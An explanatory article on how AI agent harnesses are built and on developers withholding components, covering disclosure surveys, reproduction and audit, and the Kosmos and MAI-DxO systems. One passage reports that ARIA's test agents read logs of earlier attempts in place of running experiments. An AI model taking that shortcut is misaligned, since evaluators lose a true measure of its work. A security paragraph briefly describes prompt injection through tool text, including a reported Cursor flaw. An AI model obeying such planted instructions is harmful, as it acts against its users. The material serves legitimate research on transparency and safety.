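# Undisclosed proprietary components in AI agent systems: replication and outside audit when key parts are withheld

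## What an agent system is made of and which parts are withheld

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The model by itself takes in text and produces text. The software gives it instructions, runs the searches and commands it requests, stores the results, and blocks actions the operator has ruled out. Engineers call this software the harness, or sometimes a scaffold. The model and its harness together form an agent system. Companies sell agent systems for programming, research and office work. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey which found that a fifth of quantitative social scientists regularly used programming agents in early 2026.

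Developers often publish results for an agent system without publishing the whole system. A company may name the model and report a test score but withhold the instructions, the memory design or the checking steps. Other researchers then cannot easily tell what produced the score or whether they could reproduce it, and anyone assessing the system's safety has to trust some controls they cannot inspect. How much this matters depends on which part is missing and what the outsider wants to find out.

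### From model to agent

A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next and cannot run a command. The harness makes up for both with a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends it to the model. The model may return a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as listing the files in a folder. The harness then carries out the action, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer, a message with no tool call.

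Anthropic gives a worked example in its documentation for Claude Code, a rival product. A user asks for a fix to failing software tests. On the first turn, the model requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. On the second, it requests the contents of two files. On the third, it edits one of them and requests another test run, which passes. On the fourth, it reports that the job is done. The operator can cap the number of turns, and a cap of two would have stopped this run before the edit, so a single setting can determine whether an agent succeeds.

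The prompt grows with every turn, but the model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the conversation nears that limit, the harness compacts it by replacing older messages with shorter text. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens.

A harness can be very small. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven programming agents. The smallest has about 100 lines and a single tool. Its developers report test results in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, although the tests used different models and were run at different dates. Most of the extra code in the large products is for safety, error recovery, cost control and letting users add features.

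### The eight components of a harness

There is no settled list of what a harness contains. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) propose eight components and use them as headings for a public record of how a harness is set up. They kept a component only if it recurs across systems, has its own mechanism or way of failing, and could plausibly change what the agent can do, how safe it is, how easily others can audit it or what it costs. They illustrate all eight with one research agent that works through a web browser.

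Orchestration and planning set the order of work. The research agent draws up a search plan, compares sources in stages, and stops once it has answered the questions. Context and memory determine what the model receives at each call and what the system keeps for later. In this agent, the model receives the research question, the retrieved pages and the working notes, and the system keeps the source list and findings for the whole session. The tool and action interfaces turn the model's output into actions. The agent's four available actions are running a web search, opening a page, extracting text from a PDF and taking notes. Operational knowledge is the body of standing instructions, which here tell the agent to prefer primary sources, record addresses, keep quotations apart from summaries and flag conflicting evidence.

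Two further components limit what the agent may do. Sandboxing sets the technical boundary, so the research agent can reach certain websites and one project folder but cannot run a file it has downloaded. The permission model determines which actions inside that boundary are automatic, which need the user's approval, and which are forbidden. The agent can search and read without asking, but it needs approval to sign in to a site, upload a file or submit a form.

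For verification, evaluation and observability, the harness checks that the cited pages support the agent's claims and logs each search, page visit and tool call. The last part, the execution runtime, manages long jobs. It saves progress after each research stage, retries pages that fail to load, resumes from saved notes, and stops the run at a time limit.

Other classifications merge some of the more similar components. Barbaste and colleagues, for example, count seven subsystems and put permissions and isolation under one heading. Gertler and colleagues keep them separate because either can fail while the other holds. An agent confined to its folder can still delete everything in it without asking, which is a permission failure inside an intact sandbox. If a process has already escaped its sandbox, no approval rule can contain it. When a developer discloses only that a product has a "security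 layer", readers cannot tell which of the two failures to worry about. Standing instructions and context are also distinct, because an agent with sound procedures can still go wrong by retrieving an out-of-date page.

In this scheme, the harness excludes the model's weights, its training data, and the environment in which the agent acts, such as a website or the code it edits. The model and harness are not always clearly separate, because developers now train some models together with a particular harness. Almost all the evidence for the eight components comes from programming agents, and Gertler and colleagues treat the components' fit to other kinds of work as a hypothesis.

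### Three forms of withholding

A developer can withhold any of these components in three ways. In a hypothetical example, an agent checks invoices against contracts, and its developer reports in a published technical paper that it catches 95% of overcharges.

The paper omits a second model that reads every result and sends doubtful ones back for another attempt, so readers have no reason to ask about it. The paper names a "long-term memory module" in a diagram but does not specify what the module stores, when the agent consults it or when old entries expire. It describes the permission rules in two full pages, including the threshold above which a person must approve a payment and the exceptions for known suppliers, but the company has not released the rule file.

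Real systems disclose some parts fully and withhold others in these ways. Anthropic documents Claude Code's loop, permission modes and compaction at length but has not published its source code, so Barbaste and colleagues had to study it from a snapshot in circulation. Codex CLI is open source, but one step is opaque. When a conversation grows too long, Codex sends it to an OpenAI server, which returns a shorter version that includes an encrypted item. Bolin writes that this item "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". Anyone can read the code that requests and uses the item, but not the item itself. Complete omissions are harder to illustrate because outsiders learn of them only through a leak or a later publication.

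### Reproduction, replication and audit

People can check a published result in several ways, and each requires something different from the developer. Reproduction means running the original code, prompts and data again to see whether the result returns. Replication means rebuilding the system from its description and testing whether the result holds. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) notes that scientific disciplines use these terms in contradictory ways. The Association for Computing Machinery, which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its definitions of the two terms in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), so its badges from before mid-May 2020 carry the opposite meanings.

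A formula from Gunsilius and colleagues helps to show what reproduction requires. They study agents that analyse data, and write the analysis that an agent settles on as

Q = Aᵣ(D, Ξ)

where D is the data, r is the prompt with its accompanying context, and Ξ is the randomness in the model's responses and sometimes in its tools. A stands for the agent itself, with the exact model, tools and runtime settings held fixed. To reproduce Q, an outsider needs A, r and D. A withheld tool or retry rule leaves a gap in A, and a withheld instruction leaves one in r.

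No release can include Ξ, so even a complete one will not reproduce the same text. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times each on 19 office-style tasks, with simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical sequences. The details they passed to those tools matched less well, at 0.69, and their final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Tasks with more stable tool sequences also had more correct outcomes, while variation in the details made no measurable difference. Newer models may behave differently. A reproduction should be judged by whether its results are consistent, which is also how the National Academies committee defined it.

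Hosted models can also make an agent hard to reproduce, and its developer may not be able to prevent this. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) explains that commercial providers do not guarantee identical outputs for identical inputs, even with the randomness setting at zero, partly because they update models without notice. Private data can block reproduction too. The university agent in *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) has its full code, prompts and configuration public, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because it used confidential grant records.

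A study can be replicated without its original code if the description is complete enough to build from. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tested this on 48 social-science papers. They gave AI agents the original data and a description of the methods, hid the code and the results, and found that the agents could largely recover the published findings. Some failures were the agents' errors, and others came from papers that left steps unspecified. But in *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce machine learning papers, the success rate fell considerably when no code was available. An agent system is also harder to rebuild than a statistical analysis. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, point out that its model, prompts, tools, retry rules and environment all depend on one another, and that a change in any of them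 can alter the agent's behaviour before a second team starts work. They recommend publishing complete records of the original runs, which others can re-analyse without rerunning the system.

An audit does not require publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. It can include verification (confirming that a specific claim is true) and evaluation (measuring what a system does or how its developer operates). The paper argues that audits of the leading AI companies need deep access to non-public information, under terms that keep it confidential. The public then relies on the auditor's competence and independence instead of inspecting the information itself.

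An outsider could write a working substitute for the invoice agent's permission rules because the paper describes them well, though without the original file this would count as replication. The outsider would have to guess at the memory module. If the rebuilt agent then didn't reach the 95% figure, nobody could tell whether the guess or the original claim was wrong. The unmentioned second model is a worse problem, because the outsider would believe the rebuilt system was complete without it. An auditor could inspect all three components if the company opened the whole system, not only the parts mentioned in its paper.

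### Why developers withhold components

The most familiar reason for withholding components is commercial. Competitors can often rent the same model, and the same model can score several times higher in one harness than in another, so a good harness may be most of what a company has to sell. Rivals also copy what they can see. Barbaste and colleagues found that in a single quarter of 2026, Codex adopted the exact names Claude Code uses for its hooks, the points where users can attach their own code, and added a feature for importing Claude Code sessions and settings. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude while training its own model, targeting agentic coding, tool use and orchestration. By this reasoning, a competitor willing to collect outputs on that scale would gain even more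 from the code and instructions behind them.

Anthropic's response to an accidental leak in 2026 showed how much it valued its harness. On March 31, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported that the source code of Claude Code had become public. According to Small (2026), in *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Its Own Claude Code*, copies spread within hours, and the company issued more than 8,000 copyright takedown requests.

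Developers can also argue for withholding components on security grounds. Text from web pages and tools passes through the harness to the model, and an attacker can plant instructions in that text. Gertler and colleagues cite a reported flaw in a database connection for the code editor Cursor, where text from outside users passed through the same channel as trusted commands and could take effect with the agent's authority. Someone who has the exact filters and approval rules can build a private copy of the system and refine an attack until it works, without alerting the developer. Brundage and colleagues, who favour more outside scrutiny, still expect developers to publish less about some parts of their systems for fear of helping people break the safeguards.

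Developers also worry about what people might do with a system that works as intended. A harness that makes a model much better at finding software vulnerabilities would help attackers as well as defenders, and its developer could not recall it after publication. Publishing the details of safety work can be hazardous too. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already withhold parts of their threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which describe how someone might use an AI system to cause harm with these weapons.

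The remaining reason for withholding parts is to keep test answers out of training data. Developers train language models on public text, and a model that has seen a test's answers can recall them without solving the problems. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes Albert, an agent that experiments in five virtual worlds with invented laws of nature. ARIA describes Albert's two forms of memory and its five roles, which include proposing hypotheses and condensing the notes. It also discloses that each world has around five rules and three to six instruments, but withholds all other details of the worlds to keep them out of training data. The worlds are part of Albert's environment, not its harness, but nobody can reproduce the scores without them.

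ARIA had practical reasons to be cautious about publishing the rules of its worlds. In early runs, agents with access to logs of previous attempts sometimes read them instead of running new experiments, so the agency had to isolate each run. Publishing the rules would be a larger leak of the same kind, and ARIA would then have to build new worlds for the other models it plans to test.

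## How much developers and papers disclose about their agents

Three surveys from 2026 measure how much of an agent system outsiders can see. They cover commercial products, the papers behind well-known benchmarks, and agents built for scientific research. Of the commercial agents, 23 of 30 are fully closed source, while 20 of 24 research agents have published code. Most of this difference comes from what each team sampled and what it counted as disclosure.

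### Commercial products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026), by researchers from Cambridge, MIT and other institutions, documents 30 agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. The researchers chose general-purpose products that people can use without engineering skills and that either drew wide public interest or came from a large or prominent developer. Twelve are chat tools such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, five operate a browser or device, and 13 are platforms on which businesses automate their own work.

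The team tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent, from price and legal owner to memory design, approval rules and safety tests. Seven of its members read documentation, websites, demos, papers and policies, and a second annotator reviewed every entry. They did not test how the agents behaved, and for open-source agents they read the documentation but not the code. They entered "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they had confirmed that a feature was absent. They then gave the companies four weeks to correct the draft entries. About 23% replied, but only four of 30 offered substantive comments.

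The team found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). More than half of these gaps (135) are in eight safety fields, which cover guardrails, sandboxing, the risks evaluated, internal safety results, outside testing, benchmark scores, bug bounties and known incidents. These fields have 240 entries in total, and 56% are empty, compared with about 8% of all other entries. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in one.

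Developers document what their agents connect to more readily than how they are restricted. Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools, but only nine have a documented sandbox or similar isolation. By another count, nine agents have no documented guardrails of any kind. Seven developers have open-sourced their harness code, including OpenAI for Codex and Google for Gemini CLI. Only nine agents come with published benchmark scores.

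Missing safety information matters most for agents that act with little supervision. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page identifies 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy and lists only four with any published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Four may be too many, because Claude Code's entries for risks evaluated and internal results both cite a section of the system card, or safety report, for Opus 4.5, which is a model. Elsewhere in their paper, Staufer and colleagues say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have their own system cards. A model's safety report may not cover the permission rules and memory that a harness adds. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer criticises developers for concentrating on the underlying model and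 publishing little about the safety of the agents they build on it.

A filled field may also reflect very little disclosure. The entries average 14 words, and the one for Claude Code's memory design reads "Hierarchical markdown memory". Anthropic has published more than that, but a developer that published only those three words could have received the same entry. HubSpot names the firm that tested the security of its Breeze agents but publishes neither the methods nor the results. Many components that developers name but don't specify would therefore count as disclosed, so the 17% figure is a lower limit on what they withhold.

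Small differences between types of agent are weak evidence. The University of Cambridge's article reported 198 gaps and ranked browser agents worst on safety disclosure, at 64%, with enterprise agents at 63%. The revised paper reports 227 gaps and ranks enterprise agents worst, at 66%, with browser agents at 60%. The five browser agents have only 40 safety entries in total, so a few corrections can reverse the order. Chat agents had the fewest gaps in both versions.

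### Benchmark papers

Readers of a research paper need to know how a test was run, whereas customers reading a company's product documentation may not care. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, May 2026) was prompted by a failed attempt to compare two reports. The reports gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults. The scores came from different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, the researchers still could not decide which one to cite.

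They then examined twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks set tasks for agents, such as finding information on websites or repairing code. The other four (HumanEval, MMLU, GSM8K and MBPP) are static, meaning the model answers questions without acting in an environment. One auditor read each paper and its public code repository, then scored five fields as absent (0), partial (0.5) or disclosed (1).

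| Field | What the auditor looked for | Mean, eight agent papers | Mean, four static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, task set and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness specification | Harness version, instructions, tools, stopping rule and exact environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling settings, number of attempts and date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money spent | 0.00 | 0.50 |
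| Failure breakdown | Counts for each type of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | Average of the applicable fields | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the agents. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether a score came from one attempt at each task or from the best of a thousand attempts. AgentBench, which had the highest overall openness score of the eight (0.70), gave an approximate number of model calls but no token count or price.

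None of the papers specified the test environment exactly, either. Researchers usually package an environment as a container image, a file that holds the software available to the agent when it starts. A paper can identify the image by a tag, a label that maintainers can later move to a different image, or by a digest, an identifier computed from the image's contents. Some papers gave a tag, but none gave a digest. Someone who follows the same instructions a year later may therefore test an agent in a different environment without realising it.

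In Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scores, removing the harness field, which applies only to agent papers, lowers the agent average slightly, from 0.38 to 0.36. The field therefore raises that average, although the two researchers suggest that it lowers it. The static papers score higher because they identify their benchmarks precisely, break down failures more fully and earn some credit for cost. Part of the cost credit looks doubtful, because MBPP received full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench received zero although its paper also reported training time. If MBPP had also received zero, the static average would be 0.59, still well above the agent average.

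Inconsistencies like this are a risk when one person does all the scoring in a single pass. The researchers acknowledge that a second auditor could reasonably change two or three scores in either direction. The auditor scored two agent papers, OSWorld and MLE-bench, from the abstract and the repository because the web version of the full text failed to load, so those scores may be too low. The sample is also small and consists of the papers that introduced each benchmark. The SWE-bench paper scored zero for its harness partly because it tested models directly, before most of the harnesses now associated with the benchmark were developed. Later papers that report SWE-bench results may disclose more.

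The audit measured openness rather than accuracy. It found no false statements about how the tests were run, and every score of zero reflected an omission. The researchers conclude that harnesses should record these details automatically, because peer reviewers cannot easily spot missing information.

### Research agents

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, August 2026) surveyed systems that carry out stages of scientific work, such as proposing hypotheses, running experiments or drafting papers. Most of these systems work on machine learning. A literature search found 125 candidates, of which 35 met the survey's definition. The team read 26 of the 35 in full and recorded what each had released. Two were studies or position papers, which left 24 runnable systems.

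Code was available for 20 of the 24 (83%) and prompts for 17 (71%). Only nine (38%) had released seeds, which are numbers that fix a program's random choices, or execution traces, which log what the system did at each step. Two-thirds disclosed how they selected the results they reported, which matters because an agent can run an experiment many times and present only the best outcome.

Developers can publish an agent's code and prompts and still leave out how they decide what the model reads. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) shows how this can go wrong in an agent that searches records from the Linux operating system for the causes of faults. The agent's harness shortened long tool results by cutting them at a fixed point, which harmed the very task the agent was built for. Two of the seven agent frameworks examined in the paper cut tool output in the same unsafe way.

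Nobody could detect such a cut from the prompt alone. An outsider with the code could find the rule that makes the cut, but would need a trace to see which evidence was removed in a particular run. Some newer systems also rewrite their own instructions as they work, so the published prompt may differ from what the model eventually received. Ding and colleagues conclude that outsiders can rarely audit this context handling, even when the prompt text is public. They cite an experiment in which changing only a prompt's formatting moved scores by as much as 76 points. However, they did not code context handling, so "rarely" is their judgement and is not based on a count.

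The researchers' figures for released material are more reliable than their other codings. A second coder checked ten systems and agreed with the first on 90% of these entries, compared with 50% for the level of autonomy. But the second coder read only abstracts, which seldom include what a team has released. The researchers also did not test whether the repositories still ran. The 83% is therefore the share of systems with published code, and outsiders may be able to run fewer of them.

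### Why the figures do not conflict

Staufer and colleagues sampled products with large audiences or prominent developers, while Ding and colleagues searched the research literature. Academic groups usually benefit when others use their code, and they have less commercial reason to withhold it. They also seem more willing to answer questions. The first edition of the AI Agent Index had a higher response rate, which Staufer and colleagues attribute to the academic groups it included.

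The standards differ as well. All eight agent benchmarks in the twelve-paper audit have a public code repository, so a survey of code availability could have counted them all as open. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi asked whether a reader could work out exactly what had run, and none of the eight scored more than half the available points on the harness field.

Released code may also omit an important component. The AI Agent Index lists Codex as one of seven products with an open harness, although Codex's compaction step is opaque. The hypothetical invoice agent would count as having released code if its developer published the main loop but not the second model.

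Researchers can find gaps like these by reading source code, but only in systems that are already open. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* compared the code of thirteen open-source programming agents and therefore excluded Claude Code. Yet Claude Code has the fullest safety entries in the AI Agent Index. A developer can document its safety work relatively well while keeping its harness closed, so openness about one is not a good guide to openness about the other.

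### What public information cannot show

A survey of public information misses whatever a developer shares in private. If a company gave an outside assessor its permission rules and test results under a confidentiality agreement, the annotators would still write "None found", as they would for a company that had run no tests. Staufer and colleagues accept that they may have missed internal evaluations. They also caution that the Chinese developers in their sample may follow standards without documenting this publicly. Only one of these developers had a published safety framework. The survey excluded agents that companies use only internally, about which outsiders know even less.

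A full set of entries can also make an agent look safer than it is, because the annotators recorded what developers had published about their safeguards without checking that the safeguards worked.

Private disclosure would fill some of these gaps, but only for the assessor. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) supports a role for outside assessors but warns that the science of measuring whether AI systems might escape human control is still immature. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about that risk that an assessor could simply confirm or reject, so assessors must rely heavily on judgement. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards from these judgements if others cannot see the basis for them.

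## Systems published without a central component, and what their outputs can still prove

Outsiders who cannot see part of an agent system can still examine what it produces. Edison Scientific, which sells AI agents to researchers, has published very little about the component it considers most important in its agent Kosmos. But it links each statement in Kosmos's reports to the code or scientific paper behind it, so readers can check it. This works better for some claims than others. A reader can verify a mathematical proof without knowing how anyone found it, but the weight of a statistical finding depends partly on how many other analyses came before it.

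### The world model in Kosmos

Edison, a commercial spinout of the research organisation FutureHouse, launched Kosmos in November 2025. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research question, and Kosmos works on them for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Kosmos divides this work into about 200 rollouts, or separate jobs for specialised agents. On average, a data analysis agent carries out 166 and a literature search agent 36.

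Kosmos decides what to do next using a component that Mitchener and colleagues call a structured world model. They present it as the system's core advancement but explain how it works in only a few sentences. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten analysis and literature tasks, adds summaries of the results to the world model, and then queries it to propose tasks for the next cycle. Once Kosmos "believes it has completed the research objective", it writes three or four reports.

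One of the paper's examples shows what the world model has to keep track of. Researchers asked why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early, are especially vulnerable to ageing. An analysis of mouse data identified a gene more active in these neurons than in similar ones elsewhere. A literature search linked the gene to the upkeep of cell membranes. Later analyses found that the activity of this gene and nine related ones fell with age. Kosmos then proposed that ageing neurons display a signal that prompts immune cells to remove them. Each step built on earlier results, so the final hypothesis depended on what the world model kept and returned when queried.

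The rest of the paper adds almost nothing about this component. The methods section explains how scientists prepared the datasets and checked seven discoveries. The supplement contains the research questions given to Kosmos and the instructions given to human evaluators. The public code repository holds the scripts for the paper's analyses and figures. The two specialised agents are better documented, because the paper cites an earlier publication on each. Someone rebuilding Kosmos would still have to guess:

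- what the world model contains, which could be a list of plain-text summaries, a table of hypotheses with a confidence level for each, or a graph that links findings to evidence
- which model writes the summaries, how long they are, and whether they include analyses that failed
- what Kosmos does when two results conflict, and whether it ever revises or deletes an entry
- how much of the world model Kosmos consults when it proposes new tasks, and how it chooses among the proposals
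- when Kosmos stops, since the scientists' evaluations covered runs of up to 20 cycles but one of the seven discoveries came from a run of 35
- how Kosmos selects findings from about 200 rollouts for its reports
- which language models it uses, and with what settings

Mitchener and colleagues also do not establish how much the world model contributes. They report no run of Kosmos without it. They compare Kosmos with earlier systems that ran for fewer iterations, but those systems differ in other ways too, so better language models or a larger computing budget might explain much of the improvement.

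### What the published prompts reveal

The prompts in the supplement let readers check some of the paper's claims about Kosmos's independence. For example, Mitchener and colleagues write that Kosmos devised, "without explicit instruction", a score for ranking genetic variants that protect against type 2 diabetes. But the prompt told Kosmos to rank the variants and listed the criteria, including the probability that a variant is causal, agreement between different kinds of genetic evidence, and experimental support. Kosmos's score multiplied that probability by one plus the points for agreement and experimental support. Kosmos therefore chose the formula, using criteria the researchers had given it.

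Another prompt, for a study of solar cells, includes a warning that Kosmos "previously miscalculated fill factors", which measure a cell's electrical performance. The researchers had evidently run Kosmos on this kind of data before and adjusted the instructions, but the paper does not report how many earlier runs there were. In *Kosmos*, their launch announcement, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) write that Edison often runs the agent several times on the same objective to sample different lines of research.

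People also shaped one of the final reports. For a study of Alzheimer's disease, Kosmos produced one report after 8 cycles and another after 35. The team found the earlier report more coherent, wrote new titles and summaries based on it, and had Kosmos generate a final report from those summaries and all 35 cycles of work. Mitchener and colleagues disclose this in their methods section. Anyone trying to replicate the discovery would need to replace the team's judgement as well as the world model.

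### A different definition in 2026

In May 2026, Edison published a second account of Kosmos, *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026). It defines the world model as "the agent's predictions for the outcome of an experiment", whereas the 2025 paper had presented it as a way to manage the output of many agents. A system could store both predictions and summaries, but the two descriptions would lead to different rebuilds. A team working from the 2025 paper would probably build a shared notebook, while a team working from the 2026 account would build a forecasting system and could measure how often its forecasts came true. The difference is unlikely to come from a misunderstanding between colleagues, because Rodriques and Hinks credit White, the first author of the later account, with designing the original world model.

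Kosmos had also changed. The original, which White and colleagues call "Legacy Kosmos", took a single prompt, worked without further input and sent each task to an agent with its own hand-made tools. In the new version, the world model belongs to a persistent agent that writes code for almost everything, discusses the work with the scientist and can call other agents to help. Edison describes the new sandbox in detail. Each agent works in an isolated container, and a proxy adds passwords and other credentials only as requests leave the container. Edison also hosts its own copies of the software packages that agents install. A drug company would want these details before giving the agent access to its data, but they don't explain how the world model works.

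The redesign makes the 2025 results harder to reproduce, because a scientist who entered the original prompts into Kosmos now would be testing a different system. For the same reason, the accuracy figures in the 2025 paper may not apply to the current product.

### How often the statements were right

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked expert scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The experts could not see the code or citations that Kosmos had used. They checked statements based on data by running their own analyses, and statements based on literature by searching for supporting papers. They judged the remaining statements, which interpreted or combined results, by whether the conclusion followed reasonably from the context.

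The experts supported 79.4% of the statements. The paper gives only percentages, but these match the counts below.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

The intervals show how far each figure could be off through chance in the selection of statements. For a share p in a sample of n statements, the standard error is

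√(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives about 4 percentage points for the overall figure. The table uses Wilson's method, a refinement that works better for small samples. The synthesis figure is very imprecise because it rests on 19 statements. Kosmos might be right about three-quarters of the time when it interprets results, or only about a third of the time. The gap between synthesis and data analysis is 28 points, or a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real.

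These intervals are too narrow because they treat the 102 statements as independent. Statements in the same report share a dataset, and one early mistake can make several of them wrong. If statements within a report had a correlation of just 0.05, with about 34 statements per report, the overall standard error would rise from 4 points to about 6.5. Edison also chose the three reports as representative, and readers cannot check that choice without information about the other reports.

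The synthesis result is worse than it first appears, because the evaluators were told to assume that the context was correct and to decide only whether the conclusion was a reasonable inference. Eight of the 19 conclusions still failed. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. This matters because scientists would use Kosmos for its conclusions as well as the calculations behind them.

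Errors also accumulate over a report. According to the paper, each report contains three or four narratives of about 25 claims each. At the overall accuracy of 79.4%, about five claims in each narrative would be wrong, and the scientist would not know which ones. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that finding the valuable discoveries takes a lot of expert time.

That time complicates Edison's claim that one run does about six months of a scientist's work. The figure is the average of estimates from seven scientists who had used Kosmos's results. Edison's own calculation gave 4.1 months, allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each data analysis. This counts all the reading and analysis, whether or not it was useful, and Rodriques and Hinks concede that Kosmos often goes down "rabbit holes".

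### What a linked notebook can show

Each data-based statement in a Kosmos report links to a notebook, a file containing the code and results of an analysis. Rodriques and Hinks say this makes the reports "fully auditable". A reader with the data can rerun the code, look for mistakes and try another statistical method. Such checks can find serious errors. In one of the paper's examples, an expert could not reproduce a strong correlation between two measurements in mice, and concluded that the agent had mixed up the values for some animals.

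Readers cannot tell from the notebooks why Kosmos chose those analyses over others. A narrative draws on eight or nine rollouts, so a report with four narratives cites at most 36 of the roughly 200 in a run. The others might include failed attempts to confirm a reported finding, or promising leads that Kosmos dropped.

The number of failed attempts affects how much a successful one should count. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If each of the 166 data analyses in a run tested one hypothesis, and all the hypotheses were false, about eight would still look significant. Someone who saw only the notebooks for those eight could rerun them and find nothing wrong. A full list of the analyses would reveal the problem, as would testing the eight findings on new data.

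Edison tested some of its findings this way. It had its own data analysis agent check the hypothesis about ageing neurons on mouse data from another research group and on human data. All five analyses of the new mouse data supported the hypothesis, as did four of the five analyses of the human data. Testing on new data protects much better against chance findings than rerunning a notebook does. But Edison used its own agent and told it which claim to test, so this tested the claim, not whether Kosmos could find it again. Mitchener and colleagues warn that separate runs may not arrive at the same discoveries.

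Outputs can also show that a system can do something, even if nobody outside knows how it works. In one test, Kosmos received data from a study of brain cooling in mice that was unpublished at the time, so it could not have copied the answer from a published paper. It reached the same main conclusion as the human researchers, and its estimates for the 15 most affected molecules almost exactly matched theirs. A single success doesn't show how often Kosmos would succeed on other datasets. To estimate that, outsiders would need a record of every run, including the failures.

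### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft has described the central component of its medical system MAI-DxO more fully than Edison has described the world model, but not in enough detail for anyone to run it. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) tests MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the benchmark, SDBench, the agent starts with a short summary of a patient's condition and must ask questions, order tests and decide when it has enough information to make a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals only what the agent asks for. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published answer.

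MAI-DxO is a harness that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that best distinguish between them. The others look for evidence against the leading diagnosis, object to wasteful spending and check the panel's work for consistency. With OpenAI's o3 model and no spending limit, the panel diagnosed 81.9% of cases correctly, at an average cost of $4,735 per patient. With a simple prompt, o3 alone reached 78.6% at $7,850. The gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the saving was. Most other models became significantly more accurate with the panel.

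The 2025 paper includes the simple prompt used for the comparison, the marking scale and a full transcript of one case, but not the instructions for the five doctors. Anyone rebuilding the system would also have to guess how certain the panel must be before it makes a diagnosis, and how the most accurate version, which runs several panels at once, chooses a final answer. There appear to be further rules, because in the transcript the doctor responsible for costs approves a biopsy under a "tissue-proof rule" that the paper's description of the five roles does not mention. About releasing materials, Nori and colleagues said only that they were exploring whether to make SDBench public.

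In October 2026, *Science* published a new version of the study, which Microsoft announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that the system still simulates a panel of clinical experts. 박 (2026) reported in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that it diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly. General physicians diagnosed 22% correctly without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

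박 reported that Microsoft also agreed to share SDBench's evaluation code and its method for estimating costs with researchers. Other teams could then test their own agents under the same rules and compare the results with Microsoft's. But neither the code nor the method contains the panel's instructions, so a team could not use them to reproduce the 83% score. That score also differs from all the main 2025 results, which were 79.9%, 81.9% and 85.5% for different settings. A reader would need the exact configuration behind each score to learn what had changed.

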